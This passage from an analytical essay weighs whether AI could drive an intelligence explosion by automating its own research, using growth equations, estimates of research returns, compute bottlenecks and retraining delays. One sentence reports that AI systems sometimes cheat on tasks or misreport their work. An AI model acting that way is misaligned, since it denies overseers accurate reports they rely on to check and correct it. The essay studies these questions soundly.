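Here *A* is algorithmic efficiency, *L* is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort, and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. The role of β is easier to see after dividing both sides by *A*, which gives the percentage growth rate of efficiency:

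growth rate = δ *L*<sup>λ</sup> / *A*<sup>β</sup>.

If β is 0.5 and efficiency has quadrupled, the same staff can improve it at only half the original percentage rate. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples of easy gains that AI researchers have already made and cannot repeat: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from.

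With a staff of constant size, growth therefore slows down. Jones's own explanation for the long exponential rise of technology, which Ord recounts in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, was that better technology had allowed the population to keep growing. Machine researchers could multiply much faster than people. On a fixed amount of compute *C*, their number is

*L* = *C* × *A*,

if one unit of compute runs one researcher at the starting efficiency. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

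d*A*/d*t* = δ *C*<sup>λ</sup> *A*<sup>1+λ−β</sup>,

so the growth rate is proportional to *A*<sup>λ−β</sup>. It rises as efficiency improves if λ is greater than β, and falls if λ is smaller.

Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, and a laboratory doubles its efficiency. It can now run twice as many researchers, which by itself speeds up progress by a factor of 2<sup>0.6</sup>, or 1.52. But the remaining ideas are harder to find, which slows progress by a factor of 2<sup>0.5</sup>, or 1.41. On balance the growth rate rises by 7%, and the next doubling takes 93% as long as the last. If β were 0.75 instead, the growth rate would fall by 10% and the next doubling would take 11% longer.

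Researchers usually express the condition as a ratio, *r* = λ/β, called the returns to research effort. Growth accelerates when *r* is above 1. (Ord uses the same letter for the exponent 1 + λ − β, which passes 1 at the same point.) When research effort grows at a steady rate, *r* is the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. At *r* = 1.2, a doubling of cumulative effort brings 1.2 doublings of efficiency and therefore 1.2 doublings of the workforce, which is more than the next round requires.

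Ord calls this process a labour explosion because the researchers in the calculation become more numerous but not smarter. A laboratory that starts with 1,000 copies has about a million after ten doublings of efficiency. Ord also points out that even unlimited efficiency might not produce a machine more capable than people in every area. Much recent progress in AI has come from training on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and performance on other tasks may level off however much compute is available. Such a plateau would be compatible with every step of the loop, as long as the machines had reached human level at AI research before the loop started.

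### How *r* changes the pace

The following table shows how long it takes to improve efficiency about a thousandfold, which is ten doublings, if λ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes six months.

| *r* | β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.30 | 81% | 4 weeks | 28 months |
| 1.2 | 0.50 | 93% | 3.2 months | 45 months |
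| 1 | 0.60 | 100% | 6 months | 60 months |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 111% | 15 months | 100 months |

Under the equation, efficiency becomes infinite after 32 months at *r* = 2 and after 90 months at *r* = 1.2. This cannot happen in practice because a research cycle has a minimum length, and any upper limit on efficiency would also prevent it.

Values of *r* just above and just below 1 have similar effects at first. A thousandfold gain takes 51 months at 1.1 and 75 months at 0.9. Growth accelerates in the first case and fades in the second, but someone watching only the first two or three doublings could hardly tell them apart.

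The table also leaves out the jump in labour when machines take over the research. Suppose human researchers would have needed six months for the next doubling, and automation multiplies research labour by 100. If λ stays at 0.6, progress becomes 16 times as fast, and the first doubling takes about 12 days. Even with *r* at 0.8, ten doublings then take a little over six months. Each takes longer than the one before, but the tenth takes only about a month. At the old pace, ten doublings would have taken five years.

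So a value of *r* below 1 rules out growth that keeps accelerating, but not an explosion in the broad sense. Someone who objects to the latter would have to argue that the jump would be small, or that something other than labour would hold research back. Twelve days is too short if each doubling needs a newly trained model, because, according to Chan and colleagues, the largest training runs can take three months or more.

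### Published estimates

Researchers estimate *r* by comparing how fast efficiency has grown in a field with how fast research effort has grown there. If efficiency doubled every year while effort doubled every two years, *r* would be 2. Tadepalli collects the published results and adds his own.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) divided rates of software progress in particular areas of AI by the growth of research inputs, and got a range of 1 to 4. Davidson and Thomas Houlden (2025) used progress in computer vision. Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024) used computer chess, which has a long record of steady improvement. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) studied three areas, including vision and language models, and measured research labour by counting the distinct authors who had published in each.

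| Estimate | Field | Central value of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mostly language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Particular areas of AI | None given | 1 to 4 |

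Most of the central values are above 1, but only Ho and Whitfill's result for language models has a range that lies entirely above it. That result is the most relevant, since language models are the systems that would do the research. But it depends heavily on who counts as a researcher. If Ho and Whitfill defined the field too narrowly, they missed people in neighbouring fields whose ideas also helped. This would distort *r* if the number of those people grew at a different rate from that of the researchers they counted.

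Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's figures to work out how quickly progress could accelerate after full automation:

1. They average the central estimates from the three areas, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so *r* is about 1.4.
2. Each doubling of efficiency then multiplies the growth rate by 2<sup>0.39</sup>, or 1.31, and each doubling takes 76% as long as the last.
3. For the growth rate to rise tenfold, efficiency has to double about 8.5 times.
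4. They assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, from a recent estimate of how quickly better software reduces the compute needed for training.
5. The doublings add up to about 17 months. By then, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The λ of 1.40 in this calculation is hard to believe, because it means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace by 2.6, when duplicated effort should keep that multiple below 2. With λ at 0.6 and the same *r*, a tenfold acceleration takes about 37 months instead of 17, and requires about 20 doublings of efficiency. That is a millionfold improvement, compared with 360-fold in Chan and colleagues' calculation, and nobody knows whether it is possible on existing chips. We can therefore infer little from *r* alone about how soon a tenfold acceleration would arrive, or whether the process would run out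 of possible improvements first.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. Researchers have tested these growth models mainly on fields that grow by a few percent a year, and an intelligence explosion would be far faster. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after the main stage of training and better programs for giving models tools, so the true *r* could be higher. They also mention that one genius may be worth more than any number of mediocre researchers, in which case gains in capability would add more labour than a head count suggests, and *r* could be higher for that reason too. A sceptic about better minds can accept this up to the level of the best human researchers, but has to leave out any gain beyond that.

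### How fast efficiency is improving

Much of the disagreement about *r* comes from disagreement about efficiency itself. Tadepalli pools four measurements. Staff at the leading AI laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022, and dividing each measurement by that growth gives four very different values of *r*. (The division uses logarithms, because *r* compares numbers of doublings.)

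| What the researchers measured | Improvement per year | Implied *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of running a model that reaches a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a science test, after removing hardware gains | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
| Compute needed to train a language model to a fixed performance | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
| Compute needed to train a vision model to a fixed performance | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| Gains in training language models that do not depend on the scale of training | 1.09-fold | 0.10 |

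The lowest figure comes from a team that retrained older kinds of language model with and without particular innovations, and could account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. A factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on how much compute a developer uses, leaving only a 2.6-fold gain that was independent of scale. One of the scale-dependent changes is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which saves a great deal of compute in large training runs and relatively little in small ones.

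This result matters for a software intelligence explosion because compute would no longer be growing. If past progress came mostly from methods whose benefits grow with scale, then progress on a fixed stock of chips could be much slower than one would predict from the historical record. Chan and colleagues accept that this would make existing estimates of *r* too high. But 0.10 is probably too pessimistic, because developers already have enormous amounts of compute, and a new method that works only at large scale would work at their current scale. They could still lose the further benefit that such methods bring as scale increases.

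The growth of research effort is also uncertain. Research and engineering staff across the AI sector has grown only about 23% a year, much more slowly than staff at the leading laboratories. With Tadepalli's pooled rate of efficiency progress of about 2.5-fold a year, the 23% figure would give an *r* of 4.4. If compute for experiments also counts as a research input, effort has grown faster than staff alone, and *r* falls to 0.8. The training measurements also go back to about 2012, while the staff figures cover only the years since ChatGPT came out. If staff grew more slowly in the earlier period, the true *r* for those measurements is higher than the table shows.

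The choice between training and inference efficiency matters especially to someone who doubts that minds can be better than ours, because only inference efficiency directly adds copies. Chan and colleagues count a gain in training efficiency as extra labour by assuming that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to capability, an assumption they call "potentially questionable". Such a sceptic rejects it altogether above the human level, yet most estimates of *r* use training efficiency.

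Developers can use gains in training efficiency to make models that take less compute to run, for example by training a small model for much longer than usual. But the trade-off may be poor. Tadepalli cites an estimate that cutting the compute needed to run a model tenfold takes between ten and a hundred times as much training compute. The hundredfold figure matches the weaker relation in MacAskill and Moorhouse's notes. At that rate, two doublings of training efficiency produce only one doubling of the workforce, and Ho and Whitfill's *r* of 1.89 for language models falls to 0.95.

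The direct measurement of running costs is more encouraging because the improvement was 3.2-fold, slightly faster than in training. Tadepalli gives this measurement half the weight in his pooled figure. But it comes from a small set of openly available models between April 2024 and November 2025, and its 90% interval runs from 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold.

Tadepalli's central estimate of 1.07 is only just above the threshold of 1. In his simulations, which draw each uncertain quantity from a plausible range, *r* exceeds 1 in 56% of cases. An explosion in his model also requires AI to take over the remaining human-only tasks quickly enough, and both conditions hold in 49% of cases. He warns against treating 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the ranges reflect weak evidence about past AI development. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether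 the model produces an explosion, while knowing all five of the other quantities would remove only 24%. Developers could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing how much compute their models need each year to do the same work.

### Thorstad's objections

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) makes one of the most detailed arguments against an intelligence explosion. The philosopher David Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, and he doesn't rely on doubts about whether intelligence is a single thing. He objects to the expected rate of growth, in which the general intelligence of machines grows faster and faster until it is orders of magnitude above ours. He separates this prediction from weaker economic claims about AI, which he considers highly contentious but worth taking seriously. The efficiency loop is closer to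 those economic claims, and some of his objections apply to it better than others.

Thorstad's argument that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing resources behind it hardly applies here. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather prediction and several other tasks, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. (Ord's reply about logarithmic scales covers chess and Go but not necessarily the rest.) But the efficiency loop can continue without any rise in intelligence, however it is measured. If each copy needs half as much compute, a developer can run exactly twice as many copies. Those copies do face diminishing returns when they try to make discoveries, but λ and β already account for that.

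The efficiency loop also avoids Thorstad's criticism of Chalmers, because it does not rely on Chalmers's link between intelligence and design ability. Chalmers claimed that more intelligent designers build proportionately more intelligent systems, and supported this by comparing Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, with an average person. Thorstad has two good replies. He says that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing intelligent machines. He also says that a single example from the first days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, is no evidence about what happens after many rounds of self-improvement.

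Thorstad's objection that good ideas become harder to find still applies in full when only efficiency grows. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish get caught first. For every billion dollars that companies spent on drug research, regulators approved more than forty new drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Machine researchers would face the same problem because fishing-out, he writes, is "a feature of problems, not agents". He argues that even a small decline in productivity becomes very large when it compounds over many rounds.

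Thorstad is right about this, but the workforce compounds too, and *r* compares the two effects. His own example of computer chips shows why the comparison matters. Between 1971 and 2014, research productivity in semiconductors fell 18-fold, so keeping up the pace of Moore's Law took 18 times as much research effort, or about 4.2 doublings. If chips doubled in power every two years, they doubled about 21.5 times in the same period. Despite the fall in research productivity, each doubling of effort therefore produced about five doublings of computing power, which is an *r* of roughly 5.

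The chip example shows that research productivity can fall a lot while *r* is far above 1. The loop stops only if ideas get harder to find faster than new researchers arrive. The example does not show that *r* is 5 for AI software, because the effort it measures includes spending on equipment as well as people, and Chan and colleagues note that *r* is lower when only the labour increases.

Thorstad rightly criticizes Bostrom for making the opposite mistake. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence grows at a rate equal to design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the effort that each unit of improvement takes. Bostrom assumed that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, which amounts to setting λ to 1 and β to 0 in the growth equation. His evidence was that computing power had kept doubling with roughly constant effort, but the effort had actually risen 18-fold. Recent models don't repeat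 this error, since they all give β a positive value.

Most of Thorstad's physical constraints concern hardware. Transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom, chips overheat, and new factories cost billions of dollars. Researchers can still make better use of existing chips. But software must also have limits, and Chan and colleagues agree that *r* must eventually fall below 1 as researchers approach them. The loop will stop early if those limits are only a few doublings away, but it could run for a long time if they are twenty doublings away. Present evidence does not show which is the case.

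His objection about bottlenecks follows the same reasoning as Amdahl's law, and it applies to both kinds of explosion. In the efficiency loop, the bottleneck might be training runs, experiments or tasks that the machines still can't do. The growth equation includes none of these, so a high *r* does not rule out these bottlenecks.

On the burden of proof, Thorstad thinks that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and that fast growth in the past is weak evidence of fast growth to come. A well-known model from 1960 extended the accelerating growth of the world's population and predicted an infinite population by 2026, but growth slowed. A claim about efficiency is less extraordinary than a claim about minds that surpass us as we surpass mice, because efficiency has been improving quickly for years. But the claim that this improvement will *accelerate* for ten or twenty more doublings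 still needs evidence that covers more than the recent past.

Ord's mathematics supports Thorstad on this point. Whether growth keeps accelerating depends on the whole future relationship between efficiency and progress, and nobody can infer that relationship from measurements over a short stretch without assuming its general form. Ord would treat an *r* above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and an *r* below 1 as some evidence against. He also thinks it is worth checking whether *r* is rising or falling. The equation with a constant β assumes that each doubling makes the next one harder by the same proportion. If the easy ideas run out suddenly, *r* could drop from well above 1 to well below it within a few doublings.

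### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

All the estimates of *r* describe what would happen if machines did all of AI research. Machines now do only part of it, so the current strength of the feedback is a separate question.

The answers can sound more contradictory than they are, because people use "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things. Two researchers at METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, write that very different definitions have caused a lot of confusion (METR, 2026). On a loose definition, any use of AI to improve AI would count, and that has been going on for years. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which the two had just written with seven other economists, focuses on a much stronger condition called self-sustaining acceleration. AI systems meet this condition when they can keep speeding up AI progress without any growth in human staff,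 training compute or other outside inputs.

Chan and colleagues draw on that paper when they write that automation has not yet raised productivity enough to reach the threshold, though they think newer systems are probably getting close. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) similarly says that AI is already speeding up the company's research, and that a system able to design and develop its own successor could come "sooner than most institutions are prepared for", but that "we are not there yet".

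A small change to the growth equation gives a rough idea of how far away the threshold might be. Suppose that human and machine researchers can replace each other freely, and that machines supply a share *s* of the total research labour. Doubling efficiency then doubles only that share. For a small improvement in efficiency, total labour rises by *s* times as much in percentage terms, and growth accelerates only if

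*s* × *r* > 1.

Before the loop can accelerate by itself, machines must supply more than half of the research labour if *r* is 2, more than 83% if *r* is 1.2, and more than 93% at Tadepalli's 1.07. If *r* is below 1, no share is enough.

Anthropic has published a figure that is a little like *s* but not the same quantity. By its own account, the share of its research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1% in early 2026 to 26% in August. If *s* were 26%, the loop would sustain itself only if *r* were above 3.8, which is higher than any central estimate for AI. As Tadepalli describes the method, Anthropic sorted its work into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time, and rated how far AI had automated each one. This does not measure how much labour AI adds. AI may do far more of a task than people ever did once the task becomes cheap,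 and it also helps with tasks that people still lead.

The share of code that AI writes is an even worse substitute. Writing code is only one part of research, and the studies of ordinary software companies show that a large increase in code can add little to the finished product. According to Chan and colleagues, AI systems wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic approved in May 2026, up from a few percent at the start of 2025. Putting 80% into the formula would misleadingly suggest that the loop was almost strong enough.

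The same paper reports other evidence that machines can do a growing part of the job. The best systems now complete AI research tasks that take experts hours or days, while those of 2023 could manage only tasks that take seconds. One system found better solutions than human experts to a research problem in AI safety, and in some situations AI is more accurate than experts at predicting which research ideas will work. An automated pipeline also proposed ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop, though workshops can have lower standards than their main conferences. However, OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks from the company's own research that experienced people can finish in hours or days. Systems also sometimes cheat on tasks or misreport what they have done, so people have to check their work.

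This evidence mostly concerns *s*, the share of research labour that machines can do, which could rise quickly if present trends continue. Chan and colleagues mention a tentative extrapolation in which AI can complete research projects lasting several months by the middle of 2028. The evidence is less informative about *r*, and even a large *s* makes little difference if each doubling of effort brings less than one doubling of efficiency. The rapid progress of the last few years doesn't settle the matter, because staff and compute also grew rapidly, so the progress could have happened without any feedback.

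Better evidence would come from a laboratory whose progress kept accelerating while its staff and compute stayed the same, but no leading developer is likely to hold both fixed on purpose. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring AI companies to report how they divide their research spending between people, compute for running machine researchers, and compute for experiments. With those figures, economists could estimate *r* from actual research inputs instead of the number of people who publish papers.

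## Computing power for experiments

A laboratory that makes its AI researchers twice as efficient can run twice as many of them, but it still has the same chips to test their ideas on. Researchers can rarely tell by reasoning alone whether a new training method will beat the old one, so they train models both ways and compare the results. *From AGI to ASI* is otherwise optimistic about automated research, but it limits its argument to the thinking involved because AI researchers will still need to run experiments and collect data.

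Experiments and other exploratory work already take most of the compute that goes into research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, and only about 10% of that on the final training runs for the models it released. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that as AI takes over the research, a leading company will use 35% of its chips for experiments and only 5–10% to run the AI researchers. A company with that allocation could double its number of AI researchers with another 5–10% of its chips, but doubling its experiments would take another 35%.

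### How far thought can replace chips

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how readily one input can replace another. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a laboratory that minimises its costs will use about σ% more compute per worker. When σ is near 0, the laboratory keeps nearly the same mix whatever the prices, because adding one input helps little without adding the other. When σ is above 1, either input can largely replace the other.

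The standard formula for the research effort *F* that a laboratory gets from labour *L* and experiment compute *E* is

*F* = [γ*E*<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup> + (1 − γ)*L*<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup>]<sup>σ/(σ−1)</sup>,

where γ is the weight of compute. Suppose that both inputs start at 1 and have equal weights, and that the laboratory then multiplies its labour by 100 without buying any chips. If σ is 0.5, the exponents are −1, and *F* is 1/(0.5 + 0.5/100), or 1.98. A hundred times as many researchers do not quite double the research effort. If σ is 2, *F* is (0.5 + 0.5 × √100)², or about 30.

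| σ | Effort with 100 times the labour | Effort with 10,000 times the labour | Limit with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 3.7 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 6 | 15 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 | None |

Whenever σ is below 1, a fixed stock of chips caps research effort, much as waiting does in Amdahl's law. The cap is the same whether the extra labour comes from more researchers or faster ones. More chips raise the cap, since doubling both inputs always doubles *F*.

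### What the spending of AI companies shows

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put this formula into the growth equation, so that research effort replaces labour alone. They assume that AI can do everything a human researcher does, hold the stock of chips fixed, and ask when efficiency would grow explosively:

- If σ is above 1, the condition is the usual one, that *r* is above 1.
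- If σ is exactly 1, (1 − γ) × *r* must be above 1. With equal weights, *r* must be above 2.
- If σ is below 1, efficiency can explode only if ideas get *easier* to find as research advances. Whitfill and Wu think this implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then cause an explosion too.

They estimated σ from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each company and year, they collected or estimated the number of staff, average pay, the rental price of chips and the compute available for research. They then measured how much compute per employee rose as labour became more expensive relative to compute.

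Compute became far cheaper relative to wages over the period, and the companies bought much more of it per employee. This gives an estimate for σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which means that a company uses about six times as much compute per employee when wages double relative to the price of compute. If σ is that high, labour and compute are good substitutes, and a shortage of chips need not stop an intelligence explosion.

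But researchers may need experiments close in size to the best current models, which kept growing. Whitfill and Wu repeated the estimate using the number of near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute. They calculated this number by dividing each company's research compute by its training compute. The new estimate of σ was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. Their model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. If σ is 0, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

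The same spending pattern is consistent with both results. Suppose the price of compute falls to a tenth of what it was, while the largest models come to need a hundred times as much compute. A near-frontier experiment then costs ten times as much. If companies spend a growing share of their money on compute, they may be switching to an input that is getting cheaper, which suggests that the inputs are substitutes. Or they may be paying more for experiments because they can't do without them, which suggests that the inputs are complements.

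The estimate near 0 rests on weak data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments stayed constant, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The ratio also depends on what counts as research. Epoch AI counts only the run that produced a released model as training, not the trial runs before it. By its figures, OpenAI used about nine times as much compute for other research as for final runs. An error in the ratio would not distort the estimate of σ if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

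The estimate of 2.58 is fragile too. It falls to 1.49 (standard error 0.67) with only the data from 2020 onward, and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute differently. They describe the 0.89 result as similar, but it is on the other side of the threshold.

Even if σ is exactly 1, whether progress can accelerate depends heavily on how much past progress was due to compute. The forum post *I put roughly 50% probability on feasibility of software-only singularity* estimates that algorithms improve three- to fourfold a year, while labour grows 1.6-fold (after an allowance for duplicated effort) and hardware grows fourfold. If labour caused all the progress, each doubling of labour produced about 2.7 doublings of efficiency. If labour and hardware have equal weights, doubling labour alone produces only about 0.7 doublings, too little to sustain acceleration. An automatically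 generated summary of Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* reports a similar drop, in which giving compute a weight of two-thirds cuts the returns about threefold, to below 1. Tadepalli says experiment compute could be a strong complement to labour but leaves it out of his model, so his figure of 49% does not account for this bottleneck.

### Smaller and cheaper experiments

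Tom Davidson replies to the compute objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Researchers at Epoch AI had argued that with a σ of 0.7, a value measured in American manufacturing, an explosion would end before efficiency improved tenfold. Davidson says estimates for other parts of the economy correspond to values between about 0.45 and 0.87, and he thinks σ for AI research is most likely between 0.83 and 1. At 0.83, research could still become up to 32 times as fast, or a year of progress every 11 days. That would be an explosion in the broad sense, although Whitfill and Wu's condition for unlimited acceleration would not be met.

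One of his reasons is that the usual estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, but an explosion would multiply labour by thousands or more. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher, possibly because firms eventually invent ways of working that suit whichever input has become plentiful. Very fast researchers might reorganise a laboratory in this way in weeks instead of decades.

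Davidson also finds the low ceilings hard to believe. With a σ of 0.7, trillions of perfect researchers could make software progress only five or six times as fast as it is today. After talking to AI researchers, he thinks any ceiling below tenfold is implausible, because abundant labour could design better experiments, run them at a smaller scale, stop failures early and tune every part of the software. He acknowledges that these are informed guesses, but the option of running smaller experiments does set AI research apart from a washing-machine factory.

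The ceilings are also less meaningful than they look, because they depend on weights that nobody has measured. For a laboratory with today's chips and a hundredth of today's staff, the formula with equal weights and a σ of 0.7 implies that extra staff could never make it more than five times as fast. By that estimate, today's laboratory would already have most of that gain and could speed up by only another 35%. Yet the same formula, applied directly to today's laboratory with the same weights, gives another fivefold ceiling. Davidson's ceiling of 32 also depends on his choice of equal weights for labour and compute, and it falls to less than 8 if compute's weight is two-thirds.

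He considers the difference between a σ of 0.83 and a σ of 1 small early in an explosion. But once labour has grown a thousandfold, research is 32 times as fast if σ is 1 and only 10 times as fast if it is 0.83. Davidson estimates a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold in under a year on existing hardware.

Davidson seems to give most weight to the argument that AI can be improved in several ways, such as by writing better programs that give models tools. An explosion needs only one way that does not depend on large experiments, though he does not show how much any of them would improve AI.

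He also replies that researchers need experiments rather than chips themselves. If a better algorithm can train the same model with half the compute, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments on the chips it already has. The number of experiments then grows along with labour, whereas the objection assumes that it stays fixed.

### Tests at full scale

That reply assumes the experiments stay the same size. Developers usually use a gain in training efficiency to train a more capable model, and testing ideas for that model takes as many chips as before. Chan and colleagues note that in Whitfill and Wu's analysis, better algorithms do not by themselves remove the bottleneck, because they make research and training more efficient by the same proportion.

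It is unclear whether researchers need tests near full scale. Developers already use small models to predict how larger ones will perform, and more research could improve the predictions. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a team that can learn everything it needs from experiments a thousandth of the full size can run a thousand times as many useful experiments with the same computing power. A constant advantage of this kind does not change the conditions for an explosion, but one that kept growing as AI researchers got better at prediction would keep raising the limit that computing power sets on research progress.

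Some methods, however, pay off only in large training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case in which capability equals training compute *T* multiplied by the smaller of *T* and algorithm quality *A*. Once *A* exceeds *T*, a better algorithm adds nothing until the developer gets more chips. But the paper also suggests that researchers may have found such methods because compute kept growing, which gave them little reason to look for others. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers might look for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

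Davidson argues from history that full-scale tests cannot be essential. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than before, but algorithmic progress has not slowed. This is good evidence against a σ near 0. It is weaker evidence against a σ of 0.7, because the number of researchers also rose, which could have made up for some of the missing experiments, and because the leading companies may have acquired a growing share of the world's chips.

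A limit on the quality of minds mostly strengthens the case for an explosion in this dispute. Near-frontier experiments keep needing large amounts of compute because developers keep training more capable models. If nothing can be better than a human-level researcher, then once a company has one, a full-scale experiment needs only enough compute to train that model again, and this amount falls as training becomes more efficient. Suppose the company's experiment chips can train four such models every three months. After three doublings of training efficiency, the same chips can train 32. If the compute needed to run the model falls equally fast, the numbers of researchers and experiments grow at the same rate, and the condition for acceleration is again that *r* is above 1, whatever the value of σ.

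This argument works only if the compute needed to train models and the compute needed to run them fall together, which may not happen, and methods that save compute only in very large runs would help less as the runs shrank. But it means that someone who denies qualitative superintelligence can't object that experiments must keep growing without explaining why they would do so after the models have stopped getting better.

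### Evidence from 2026

More recent work has not narrowed the range of estimates for σ much. Cunningham and colleagues call the existing evidence inconclusive and propose that AI companies randomly vary how much labour and experiment compute each team gets. This would be expensive, so they also suggest running the experiment with AI labour instead of people, or asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

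Cunningham and colleagues also cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI evidently thinks this coding is worth more and more of the chips it could use for experiments. But the share could have risen from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%, and Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much compute any laboratory devotes to such coding.

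Measuring how much research speeds up as AI systems improve can also reveal a bottleneck, without requiring a value for σ. Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests, raised research effort by 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is a gain of about 9% per point. The true figure is probably lower, because people tend to overestimate such gains and because speeding up the engineers' work does not speed up the experiments.

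### Training the next model

Many improvements have no effect until a developer trains a new model, and the largest training runs take about three months. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much this would slow an intelligence explosion. Its central assumption is that, without retraining, the pace of progress doubles after about every five doublings of software efficiency. Retraining adds a sixth doubling, which the developer uses to train an equally capable model in half the time instead of a more capable one in the same time. Acceleration therefore takes about 20% longer. In a more extreme scenario, where one doubling of efficiency would otherwise double the pace, retraining raises the requirement to two.

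This calculation assumes that training runs get shorter as automation advances. Retraining delays progress much more if machines take over the research suddenly, while a training run still takes 100 days and software progress is already ten times as fast as today. In Forethought's simple model of that case, capability takes about 16 months to reach infinity, compared with 5 months without retraining. If the initial run takes 30 days instead, capability reaches infinity in about 10 months. Forethought concludes that an explosion lasting less than 10 months is unlikely unless training runs have already become shorter or developers can make large improvements without retraining.

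Some of the improvements that let a developer run more copies do not require retraining, such as storing a model's internal numbers less precisely so that it takes less compute to run. The rest do require retraining, but a limit on quality again makes this easier, because a developer who can't train a smarter model can put every gain in training efficiency into shorter runs. Five doublings of efficiency would cut a 100-day run to about three days. This works only if the shorter run can still keep all the chips busy, and Forethought warns that retraining could otherwise cause much longer delays.

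### Whether better judgement saves experiments

Better judgement could reduce the number of experiments needed for each success, which more copies could not do. Suppose a laboratory has enough chips to test 100 ideas a month, and 5% of the ideas it tests work. A thousand extra researchers with the same judgement would give it a longer list of ideas, but it could still test only 100, and about five would work. A researcher who could pick ideas with a 20% chance of success would get about 20 successes from the same chips.

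Copies can make up part of the difference by thinking longer about each idea before testing it. Longer thought stops helping once they have noticed everything that minds of their quality can, and a vote among them adds little if they share the same blind spots. A limit on quality therefore matters indirectly, because an explosion without qualitatively better minds would miss the gains from their better judgement. If the best human judgement picks ideas that work 20% of the time, a qualitatively better mind might get up to five times as many successes from each chip. Even a perfect judge would probably gain less than that, because some results can't be predicted without running the experiment.

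The gain from reaching the best *human* judgement may be larger. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. The median guess was six times, though eight guesses are weak evidence. Copying an AI as good as the best researcher could produce such a workforce without any mind above the human level.

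Machine judgement is also improving. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic compared models' decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview beat the researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. Winning 64% of such comparisons does not require a better kind of mind, since a person with more time to think might match the model's choices. We also can't tell from this result how many experiments the better choices would save.

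In another test, Cunningham and other researchers had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending, while people could keep adding speed at about $2,500 for each 1%. The agents' spending covered chips for experiments as well as running the agents themselves, so they may have stalled because they ran out of good ideas rather than because they lacked compute.

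## Research tasks that more copies cannot do

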